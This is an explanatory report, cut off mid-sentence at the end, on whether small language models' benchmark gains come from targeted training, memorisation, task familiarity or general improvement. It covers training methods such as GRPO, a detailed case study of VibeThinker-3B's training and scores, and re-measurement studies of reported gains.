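# Whether Small Language Models' Gains in Specific Domains Come from Targeted Training or General Improvement

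## What a higher benchmark score can mean

A language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually give a model's size as its parameter count. A small language model has few parameters for its time, currently about 1 to 14 billion, while the largest models with published counts have more than a trillion.

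*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model matched far larger models on competition mathematics and code, where most researchers had expected small models to do badly. It still trailed the larger models on a science test that relies on knowledge. Results like this raise the question of what a higher score reflects.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. AIME is an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers traditionally split their data into a training set and a test set, allow any use of the training set, and rank models on the test set. This works as long as the test set stays out of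 training. The method is less reliable for language models because they learn from much of the public web, where test questions circulate, and because their developers watch the scores and train to improve them.

### How developers train a model

The first stage is pre-training, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token in a very large body of text and code. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question.

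Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. When a stronger model wrote those answers, this is a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Some developers also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next fragment of text, which carry more information than the finished answer.

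Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it writes itself, without example answers. An automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Raschka names calculators and compilers as typical checks in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

A common algorithm for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

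1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A checker scores each answer. In RLVR a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. An update to the parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model.

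Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. For the reasoning stage of its largest models, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) kept only 3,995 questions, which were as hard as possible but still learnable for the model at that point.

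Older methods estimated the expected score with a second large network. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average score. This saves memory, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it usually requires many more answers per question. DeepSeek's first version of GRPO still scored answers with a trained "reward model". The binary rule in step 2 replaces that model with a test of whether the answer matches the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states this rule formally.

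RLVR works best in subjects where a machine can check the answers, which are also the easiest subjects to build benchmarks for. In his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert points to a public library of more than 2,500 checkable environments used for both training and testing. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks very similar to those in the benchmarks used to test it.

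### Five explanations of a gain

A higher score can reflect measurement error, which is always present to some degree. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model scores differently on a second run. Lambert's lecture reports results for 14 models, each run three times. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 0.25 on MATH, a set of competition problems. He advises treating a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores as noise.

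A model's training data may also have included the test questions or their answers. Memorising them raises the score on that test only.

In the subtler case of task familiarity, the model never saw the questions but practised their format and type. Lambert notes that a model's score can fall from 60% to nearly zero when the prompt doesn't match the format the model was trained on. A model that has learned to put its final number where the marking program reads it will gain points without getting any better at mathematics.

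This problem is an old one in school testing. Daniel Koretz, who teaches educational measurement at Harvard, told Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, that an achievement test is a small sample from a large domain, much as a poll samples voters. The sample works well when little is at stake. When the scores have serious consequences for schools, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest. Koretz uses the term "score inflation" only for gains on familiar material that do not extend to unfamiliar material. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) had already classified forms of test preparation by their likely effect on whether a gain is meaningful. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the point to AI, arguing that an influential benchmark may come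 to measure familiarity with its structure.

Domain skill is ability that holds across different tests in one domain but not outside it. *DeepSeekMath* offers a plausible case. DeepSeek ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model using only questions related to two English-language tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. The model's scores rose by about 5 points on each of those tests. They also rose on two Chinese tests, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. However, the first Chinese test consists of translated GSM8K problems, and SFT had included Chinese school mathematics, which weakens the evidence.

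The last explanation is general improvement, meaning that ability rises across domains, including ones nobody trained the model for. Something like this seems to appear in the scores of leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single statistical component captures about half the variation in scores.

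That pattern has two possible explanations, which the Epoch essay calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In the contingent one, there are many separate abilities, and developers train each one because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either case. Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker component, which distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models as strong on agentic tasks and weaker at advanced mathematics. Correlations among broadly trained models therefore cannot show that a small model trained intensively in mathematics has improved at anything else.

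Spillover can also be partial. From one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, DeepSeek produced two finished base models, one by completing the original training and the other by continuing training on math-heavy data. The mathematical version did better on MMLU (54.9% against 49.1%) and on a set of reasoning puzzles (59.5% against 55.2%), but worse on both coding tests (40.9% against 43.2%, and 52.6% against 60.4%). Additional training of any kind may explain some of the rise, but the drop in coding is hard to reconcile with improvement in every area.

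These explanations can all be true at once. Training aimed at a benchmark can produce memorised items, task familiarity or domain skill, so attributing a small model's score to "targeted training" does not identify which of them explains it. *TRACE* (2026) looks for the few missing abilities that cause most of a model's failures on a benchmark, builds artificial tasks that exercise them, and trains the model on those tasks with GRPO. This method beat training on general-purpose data. The model may well have gained real abilities, but the benchmark determined which ones it practised, so a higher score on that benchmark cannot distinguish domain skill from familiarity with the tasks.

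### Splitting a gain into parts

It helps to write the gain as a sum:

gain = measurement error + memorised items + task familiarity + domain skill + general improvement

This breakdown is a way to account for a higher score, not an established law. Its parts interact. For example, better algebra doesn't help on a question whose answer the model has memorised, or on one where the model garbles the answer format. The error term can also be negative.

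Suppose two models, A and B, each improve from 50% to 70% on the same short-answer mathematics test. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the gain (invented, in points) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 2 | 1 |
| Memorised items | 9 | 1 |
| Task familiarity | 6 | 3 |
| Domain skill | 3 | 9 |
| General improvement | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The two 20-point gains look identical on a leaderboard. On new questions in the same format, A keeps 9 of its 20 points and B keeps 18, assuming that luck does not repeat and the other parts of each gain carry over in full. On a mathematics test with an unfamiliar format, A keeps 3 points and B keeps 15. On a chemistry test, A shows no gain and B gains 6 points.

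Researchers cannot directly separate the parts of a real model's gain, but they can change the test and see how much of the gain remains, since each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Reworded questions | Fresh questions, same format | Another test in the same domain | A test in another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | No reliable gain | No reliable gain | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
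| Memorised items | Gain shrinks, most of all if the answer changes | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | No gain |
| Task familiarity | Gain stays if the format stays | Gain stays | Gain shrinks as the format differs | No gain, unless the format is shared |
| Domain skill | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Little or no gain |
| General improvement | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |

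New questions in the old format remove the benefit of memorised questions but not the benefit of being familiar with the task, so a model can do well on them and still have learned mostly how to take the test. A more direct way to correct for task familiarity is to give every model the same practice before comparing them, a procedure called train-before-test. Rewording the questions can also leave part of the gain from memorisation in place, because a model may have trained on the same problems in other words, which researchers call soft contamination.

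The column for another test in the same domain also needs careful reading, because tests of the same ability sometimes rank models differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps users check for such disagreement and check whether benchmarks cover the ability they care about. A gain that does not appear on a second mathematics test may mean only that the two tests measure different things.

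### An early case: "cramming for the leaderboard"

People suspected developers of training for the test before the current small models appeared. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) described "cramming for the leaderboard", which means deliberately training a model on data similar to the questions in public rankings. They noted that such data is easy to make because an existing strong model can generate it from a few examples. Cramming during pre-training is hard to detect, but cramming during fine-tuning may be detectable because it can damage the model's general command of language.

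They designed their test to be hard to train for. The model must write a short text that combines a few skills, drawn at random from a list of 101, with a topic from a list of 100. For one prompt, it had to write two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical inference. A list of 1,000 skills would give more than ten billion combinations of four, so a model could hardly have seen most of them in training.

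Several models that scored well on other benchmarks did poorly when asked to combine skills. Qwen-14B-Chat (14 billion parameters) beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat (70 billion) on MMLU and on standard tests of coding and mathematics. But when asked to combine just two skills, with GPT-4 grading, Qwen earned full marks on 16% of combinations and LLaMA on 28%. Mistral-7B-Instruct had outscored LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on a popular chat benchmark, but it earned full marks on only 5% of combinations, compared with 22% for the LLaMA model.

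Yu and colleagues read these reversals as evidence of cramming. For some models the evidence is thin. Falcon-180B-Chat, one of their examples, scored 27% against LLaMA-2-70B's 28% on the same measure. The reversals could also have a more innocent explanation. Combining rhetorical devices is very different from solving word problems, so a model that was good at mathematics but not at prose would show the same pattern. In the terms of the table, SKILL-MIX is a test in another domain, where task familiarity and domain skill predict much the same result. Fine-tuning on examples of the task also raised SKILL-MIX scores somewhat in preliminary work, so the researchers proposed publishing only a tenth of the skills and topics.

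### Why small models raise the question most sharply

A small model can store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 1.35 gigabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy closely followed parameter count across 93 models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that a procedure such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters as methods improve, while an arbitrary fact must be stored.

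If that is right, a small model should improve a lot at reasoning and only a little at recall, and improvement in every domain would be surprising. But a model with limited capacity could still have memorised test answers. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits, so a thousand of them would fill roughly a millionth of a 3-billion-parameter model's capacity. Recognising the questions would take more capacity, but the total would still be tiny.

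Specialising a small model is also cheap. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for its 14-billion-parameter model for Chinese school mathematics cost about $26,000 on a single server with eight processors. Raschka describes a far smaller effort, in which $42 of computing and 7,000 examples lifted a 1.5-billion-parameter model past OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME 2024, though he notes that another team doubted whether such gains are always statistically significant. At these prices, a developer can afford to train for one benchmark and try again if the score is disappointing.

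Small models also rely heavily on distillation. The Qwen3 team used it for its small models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and needed only a tenth of the computing time of its full training process. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) lists two more families with documented teachers: Meta's Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion. A teacher can pass on real skill, but it may also pass on solutions to test questions from its own training data, in wording different enough that a search of the student's data would miss them.

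### What hangs on the answer

Someone choosing a model needs to know whether its score will hold on their own work. If the gain is domain skill in mathematics, a small model may be excellent and cheap for checking calculations but poor at answering questions about medicine. If the gain is mostly task familiarity, the model may do poorly even on mathematics when the problems are untidily presented. For decisions that matter, Lambert advises running one's own evaluations.

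Forecasters have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls public benchmarks the main tool for tracking AI progress and warns that high scores may reflect contamination or narrow optimisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and uses it to look for accelerations in progress, which depends on scores reflecting something general. The "Densing Law" estimates that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li's results suggest that this trend will soon let small models match today's large ones in reasoning, but not in factual knowledge.

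The answer also matters for how fast dangerous abilities spread, although this argument rests more on inference than on measurement. Anyone can run a small model with published parameters on their own hardware, without the safeguards that a large company puts around its service. If small models' gains are general, a jump in mathematics scores means that other abilities, including harmful ones, have probably improved too. If the gains are specific to a domain, the jump is little evidence about other abilities, and the concern becomes how much it costs to specialise. A person who wanted a model with a harmful skill would have to train it for that skill, but this might cost tens of thousands of dollars or less wherever a program can check the answers. A program can easily check whether a model has broken into a test computer. Most laboratory biology is harder to check automatically, and it also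 requires the kind of detailed knowledge that small models lack most, although a search tool could supply some of it.

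## VibeThinker-3B: how a small model reached frontier scores in mathematics and code

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in June 2026. Xu and colleagues, who built it, describe its training from start to finish, so the model is a good case for examining what a small model's gain consists of.

The team had first tried its method on a smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. It has 1.5 billion parameters and starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. About $7,800 of further training raised its score on AIME 2025 from 4.3% to 74.4%, above the 70.0% scored by the original DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming-contest problems marked automatically by running each solution, its score rose from zero to 51.1%.

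The smaller model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The base model scored 16.4% and the finished model 46.7%, while blind guessing would score about 25%. A model that does worse than guessing is usually failing to give answers that the marking program can read, so the first 8 or 9 points of the gain probably reflect familiarity with the task rather than greater ability in science.

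### Questions and teachers

Weibo built VibeThinker-3B by further training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model that Alibaba trained mainly on code. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, finds little of note in the architecture, which is standard for that model family, so any improvement over the base model came from Weibo's training.

The team began with seed questions from existing datasets. It kept a mathematics question only if it came with a trustworthy answer or worked solution, and a programming problem only if it came with reliable tests. It then rewrote and expanded these seeds. A new question might combine two concepts, add a constraint or change what the solver has to find.

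The new questions had no answer key, so Xu and colleagues had strong "teacher" models answer each one several times and used the most common answer as the label. They do not name the teacher models. For mathematics, code and science, they kept several full solutions to each question so that the small model would see more than one way to reach an answer.

The team then removed repetitive text and anything that shared runs of words with the test questions. They used language models to filter out incomplete or illogical questions. They also removed solutions with a wrong final answer and code that failed when it ran.

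This process produces many difficult questions with short, checkable answers, like those in AIME and LiveCodeBench. Practicing on them could build real mathematical skill, and would certainly build familiarity with this kind of question.

### Fine-tuning in two stages

The first stage of supervised fine-tuning made five passes over material covering mathematics, code, science, general conversation and instruction following. The second stage added two passes over a much harder subset. The team removed every solution shorter than 5,000 tokens (word fragments), then ran VibeThinker-1.5B eight times on each remaining question and kept only the questions that the older model failed at least six times.

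During training, Weibo's team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Developers often keep the checkpoint with the best pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Weibo instead measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, separately for each domain. The checkpoint with the highest pass@k in a domain became that domain's specialist, and the team merged the specialists by combining their parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the specialists covered algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and the team averaged their parameters with equal weight.

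Weibo prefers pass@k because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes writes one. If a model solves a question in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5% but its pass@16 is 56%, so more than half of all groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer to reward. Under what Weibo calls the "Spectrum-to-Signal Principle", fine-tuning supplies a wide spectrum of solutions, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the ones that work.

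### Reinforcement learning with MGPO

The reinforcement learning used MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO), a variant of GRPO that the team had introduced with its smaller model. MGPO computes each answer's advantage as GRPO does, then multiplies it by a weight that depends on how often the model answered the question correctly.

Let p be the share of correct answers in the group. The weight w is

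w = exp(−γ × D)

D = p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

D measures how far the model's accuracy p is from 0.5, the point at which its success is hardest to predict. The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Xu and colleagues do not report its value, so the table below uses γ = 1 for illustration.

| Group accuracy p | Distance D | Weight w | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO → MGPO | Advantage of a wrong answer, GRPO → MGPO |
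|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.69 | +3.00 → +2.08 | −0.33 → −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 → +1.00 | −1.00 → −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.69 | +0.33 → +0.23 | −3.00 → −2.08 |

Under MGPO, a correct answer still gets a bigger push on a question with 10% accuracy than on one with 50% accuracy (+2.08 against +1.00). But correct answers are rare at 10% accuracy, so the average size of the push across all the answers in a group is smaller. It is 0.6 under GRPO and 0.42 under MGPO, compared with 1.0 at 50% accuracy under both. With γ = 4, the weight at 10% and 90% accuracy would drop to 0.23, and the model would learn very little from those questions.

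MGPO therefore determines which of the available questions training focuses on, while the choice of questions determines the domains. The model trained on mathematics first, then code, then science. It was rewarded for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed tests, and for science responses that matched the correct answer or option. Before each phase, the team removed questions that the current model always or never solved.

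The team let the 3-billion-parameter model write up to 64,000 tokens from the start. Starting with a tighter limit and relaxing it later had worked well for the smaller model, but it taught the larger one to write reasoning that was too short or incomplete, and the larger model never fully recovered. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tight limit had helped the smaller model mainly by removing rambling, and that the larger model rambled less to begin with.

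The final phase of mathematics training aimed to make correct solutions shorter. It raised the usual reward of 1 for shorter correct solutions and lowered it for longer ones, by at most 0.2, with adjustments that summed to zero. Wrong answers still received no reward, regardless of length. For example, if a group contained three correct solutions of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards would be 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84.

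### Self-distillation and instruction training

When a model is trained on one domain after another, a later stage can erase what the model learned in an earlier one, a known drawback that Raschka points out. To address this, Weibo collected correct solutions from the mathematics, code and science checkpoints and fine-tuned a single model on the mixture. This is distillation in which the teachers are the model's own earlier versions.

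The team preferred correct solutions that the student model would have been unlikely to write itself. It scored each solution by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to each token, so less likely solutions scored higher. The highest scores often came from formatting errors, so the team discarded those solutions and chose from the middle and upper range.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on following instructions. A program checked whether answers met definite conditions in the instructions, such as a format, a number of items or a required keyword. For open-ended requests, a reward model graded the answer against written criteria.

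After this stage the model scored 93.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Xu and colleagues take the score as evidence that the long reasoning training did not damage the model's ability to follow instructions, which seems fair. The score is weaker evidence of general improvement, because this stage had trained the model on similar instructions. Its 74.5% on IFBench, a newer test with different constraints, is more impressive. Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model of late 2025, scored 58.0% on the same test.

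### The scores

Xu and colleagues compare the model with more than twenty others. The table gives four models' scores on five of the tests. IMO-AnswerBench contains 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench is a difficult set of programming-contest problems.

| Test (score in %) | VibeThinker-3B (3 billion) | Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
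|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

AIME 2026 has only 30 questions, so its top scores are too close to rank. The table leaves out the higher scores the team obtained with extra computing at test time, such as 97.1% on AIME 2026. Raschka would keep those separate from ordinary pass@1 scores. He also notes that the rivals' scores come from their own reports and public leaderboards, not from one shared set-up.

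LiveCodeBench shows why models should be compared under the same set-up. There are two versions of "v6", one with 131 problems and one with 454, and models usually score higher on the longer one. Xu and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the shorter version. If they used it again for VibeThinker-3B, comparisons with rivals tested on the longer version probably put VibeThinker-3B at a disadvantage.

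VibeThinker-3B's scores are also "frontier" mainly by the standard of 2025, when most of the strong rivals in the main comparison were released. These rivals include OpenAI's o3, which VibeThinker-3B beat on AIME 2025 by 91.4% to 88.9%. By June 2026, their developers had released newer models.

Even with these reservations, the result in mathematics is remarkable. Among the eleven models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, VibeThinker-3B came first on every mathematics and coding test, but fifth on GPQA-Diamond.

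The comparison with Qwen3.5-4B is the most informative because the two models are nearly the same size. VibeThinker leads by 10 points on AIME 2026 and 28 on IMO-AnswerBench, but trails by 6 on GPQA-Diamond. General improvement alone would not produce this pattern. However, Qwen3.5-4B has a more recent base model, so some of the GPQA-Diamond gap may have existed before Weibo began training VibeThinker.

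The OJBench scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that VibeThinker reasons at frontier level. VibeThinker nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, but on OJBench it trails DeepSeek by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20, even though the problems require little outside knowledge and a computer can check every answer.

### The LeetCode test

Most of the benchmark questions had been public for months or years before Weibo released the model. To test it on newer problems, Xu and colleagues used eight contests from LeetCode, a programming practice website, held from 25 April to 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems. The model wrote four independent Python solutions to each problem, and a solution counted only if it passed all of LeetCode's hidden tests on first submission. Of the 128 solutions, 123 (96.1%) passed.

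The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes these as 128 problems, but there were 32 problems with four attempts at each. The difference matters because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Four of the five failed attempts came from a single contest, in which the model passed 12 of 16. Seven other models also passed exactly 12 in that contest. The most likely explanation is that all eight models failed the same hard problem on every attempt. If so, VibeThinker solved 31 of the 32 problems at least once, and failing one more problem on every attempt would have lowered its score by about 3 points.

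The contest results are good evidence against memorisation, because a model cannot memorise questions before they are published. Xu and colleagues do not state when they finished collecting training data, but they published on 15 June, which left little time to train on the contests in late May. The Decoder states that training had finished before the contests began. The model passed all 16 of its attempts in the latest contest.

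Xu and colleagues call the LeetCode contests an "out-of-distribution" test, meaning one unlike the training data. The contest problems were new, but code training had rewarded the model for solving problems of the same type, which are self-contained and have solutions that a program checks against tests. In keeping with that training, the developers recommend the model for "competitive programming problems (e.g., LeetCode-style)". reecdev's *VibeThinker-3B-LQ8-GGUF*, a compressed copy of the model for home computers, reproduces their warning that they did not train it to use software tools or to work as a programming agent.

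Some strong general models did worse on the same contests. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111 of the 128 and GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, passed 98, though GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 127. Professional programming mostly means finding one's way around a large body of existing code, which the contests do not test, so these scores do not establish that VibeThinker is better at programming in general.

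The LeetCode ranking is also inconsistent with other coding results. GLM-5 beat VibeThinker on LiveCodeBench (85.5% against 80.2%) and on OJBench (55.0% against 38.6%), but finished 25 solutions behind it on LeetCode. VibeThinker's score is more reliable than its rank, because the other models' results seem to come from LeetCode's public ranking of language models and may have been produced with different settings, such as a lower limit on reasoning length.

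### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, abilities differ in the kind of storage they need as well as the amount.

The strongest version of the argument is that solving contest problems takes a limited set of operations, such as trying a route, checking it against the conditions, noticing an error, going back, and combining partial results. Because the same operations apply to every problem, a model has to store them only once and needs hardly any more parameters to solve a thousand more problems. Each fact, however, takes up its own space, since knowing how one enzyme works is of little help with another. If so, a small model could reason as well as a large one and fall behind only on questions that depend on facts it has not stored.

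The scores give this some support. VibeThinker comes within 2 points of DeepSeek V3.2 on the first three tests in the table but trails by 12 on GPQA-Diamond. Extra computing at test time removed more than half of the model's errors on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics contest, but fewer than a tenth of its errors on GPQA-Diamond. More reasoning can often correct a mistake in algebra but will not supply a missing fact. Li's finding that recall of obscure facts closely follows parameter count is stronger support, because that test measured only factual recall.

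GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, is a poor measure of stored knowledge, because its questions need both facts and reasoning and its scores do not follow model size very closely. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9%, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 48 times as many. Qwen3.5-4B scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker with only a third more parameters. Part of VibeThinker's weakness in science must come from its training, including the fact that its base model was trained mostly on code. The OJBench results pose the opposite problem, because they show a large gap on a test of almost pure reasoning.

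A cleaner experiment would apply the same training to models of several sizes from one family, then compare how fast reasoning and recall improve with size. Weibo's two models don't allow this comparison because their training differed and they started from different base models, one trained for mathematics and the other for code. Scores on GPQA-Diamond rose from 46.7% for the smaller model to 70.2% for the larger, a bigger gain than the rise from 74.4% to 91.4% on AIME 2025, though AIME scores had less room to improve.

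Even if the hypothesis is right, the compact reasoning ability might apply to any problem with clear rules, or only to contest mathematics and contest code. Weibo's results cannot settle this, because every benchmark they include tests mathematics, code, science or instruction following, and each of those domains had its own stage of reinforcement learning. A test on logic puzzles, or on legal problems with all the relevant rules supplied, would have been more informative.

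Xu and colleagues deny that a 3-billion-parameter model has matched leading systems in overall ability. On the model's download page, they say they aim to find the real limits of small models in particular kinds of task, and they see small models as a complement to large ones.

### The charge of overfitting

The release caused an argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where gmays (2026) posted a press article titled *Why Weibo's tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again*. One reader dismissed the AIME score as overfitting. Another replied that if Weibo was doing this, nobody should assume that its competitors were not. The first reader did not disagree, and answered that benchmarks had always been open to gaming and that people should test models on private examples from their own work.

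The LeetCode result is strong evidence against overfitting in the sense of memorising answers, at least for code. But Weibo did train the model intensively on problems like those in the tests, which is overfitting in another sense, and Xu and colleagues describe how they did it. This doesn't settle whether the practice made the model more skilled or only more familiar with the task.

The reply about competitors is also partly right. If every developer trains for AIME, a small model that matches the large ones has matched them on a test their developers also targeted. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make AIME a better guide to performance on other tasks.

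Weibo's main defence against the charge of memorisation is that it filtered the training data. For the smaller model, Xu and colleagues removed punctuation and differences of case, then discarded any training item that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. They call this "semantic decontamination", but it compares words rather than meanings, so a reworded test question would pass. This is a particular worry for VibeThinker-3B because its training data consists partly of reworded questions. If a seed question matched a test item, rewording it could have let it through the filter.

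The team also argued that the base model for VibeThinker-1.5B could not have been pre-trained on AIME 2025 or HMMT 2025, because it came out in September 2024, before either contest existed. This rules out the contest problems appearing in Alibaba's pre-training data, but not in the data Weibo used for its own later training. Weibo published in November 2025, when both contests had been on the web for most of a year, so excluding them from its data depended on the filter.

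Researchers usually measure what a training stage contributes by running an ablation, in which they repeat the training without that stage and compare the results. Raschka notes that Weibo published no controlled ablations for most of its pipeline, and concludes that nobody can say how much of the gain came from MGPO, the shortening phase, self-distillation or the synthetic questions. The team's score tables for the 3-billion-parameter model also omit its base model, so even the total gain is unknown.

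The missing numbers matter for working out what the model learned. If most of the gain came from fine-tuning, VibeThinker learned its skills largely from the unnamed teacher models, and it may also have picked up any test solutions those models had memorised. The teachers matter less if most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model improved by practising on its own answers. A single AIME score from just before reinforcement learning began would help considerably in distinguishing these two cases.

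The most plausible explanation for most of VibeThinker's scores is domain skill in contest-style mathematics and programming. Memorisation is less likely because the model did well on five separate mathematics contests, and it could not explain the LeetCode results. It is unclear how much task familiarity adds, since nearly every test resembles the training. The case for general improvement is weak because the model's science score is ordinary for a good small model, even after a training stage devoted to science.

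Anyone can download the model, so outsiders can check these conclusions. Users have posted early trials online, but these are only anecdotes. One person ran the model on a private collection of known security bugs and it found none, though it had no tools for searching code, which such work usually needs. Another gave it a puzzle about a strawberry in an upturned cup, and it answered correctly where smaller models had always failed. The developers suggest trying it on AMO-Bench, a set of mathematics problems harder than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

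## How much of a reported gain survives repeated measurement

Some reported gains disappear when measured again, so they need no explanation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested more than twenty mathematics models on the same type of processor, with the same testing software and the settings that suited each model best. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model took the AIME and AMC contests ten times, with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) each time, and three larger tests three times.

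Several of the models are versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek distilled from R1 and other teams then trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's average score in percent, followed by the standard deviation across runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 questions from MATH.

| Model (all 1.5 billion parameters) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
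| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS project, which spent $42 on computing, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In repeated measurements, Open-RS3 beat its starting model by only 1 point on AIME 2024 and did slightly worse on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

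That verdict is a little harsh because it is based on comparing the gains with the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs is much more precise than one run. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the average is uncertain by only about 1.5 points. By that standard, FastCuRL's 7.6-point gain on AIME 2024 is also too large to be chance variation between runs, though its gain on AIME 2025 was smaller, at 4.7 points. STILL-3 is borderline, and Open-RS3 shows no clear gain.

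A second study, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), reached the same result for Open-RS3. It compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models. On 300 physics problems, Open-RS3's score changed by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.4.

### What 30 questions can show

Each of AIME's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on AIME 2026 is an average over 64 runs. The standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the contest had used 30 other questions of the same kind, is at most

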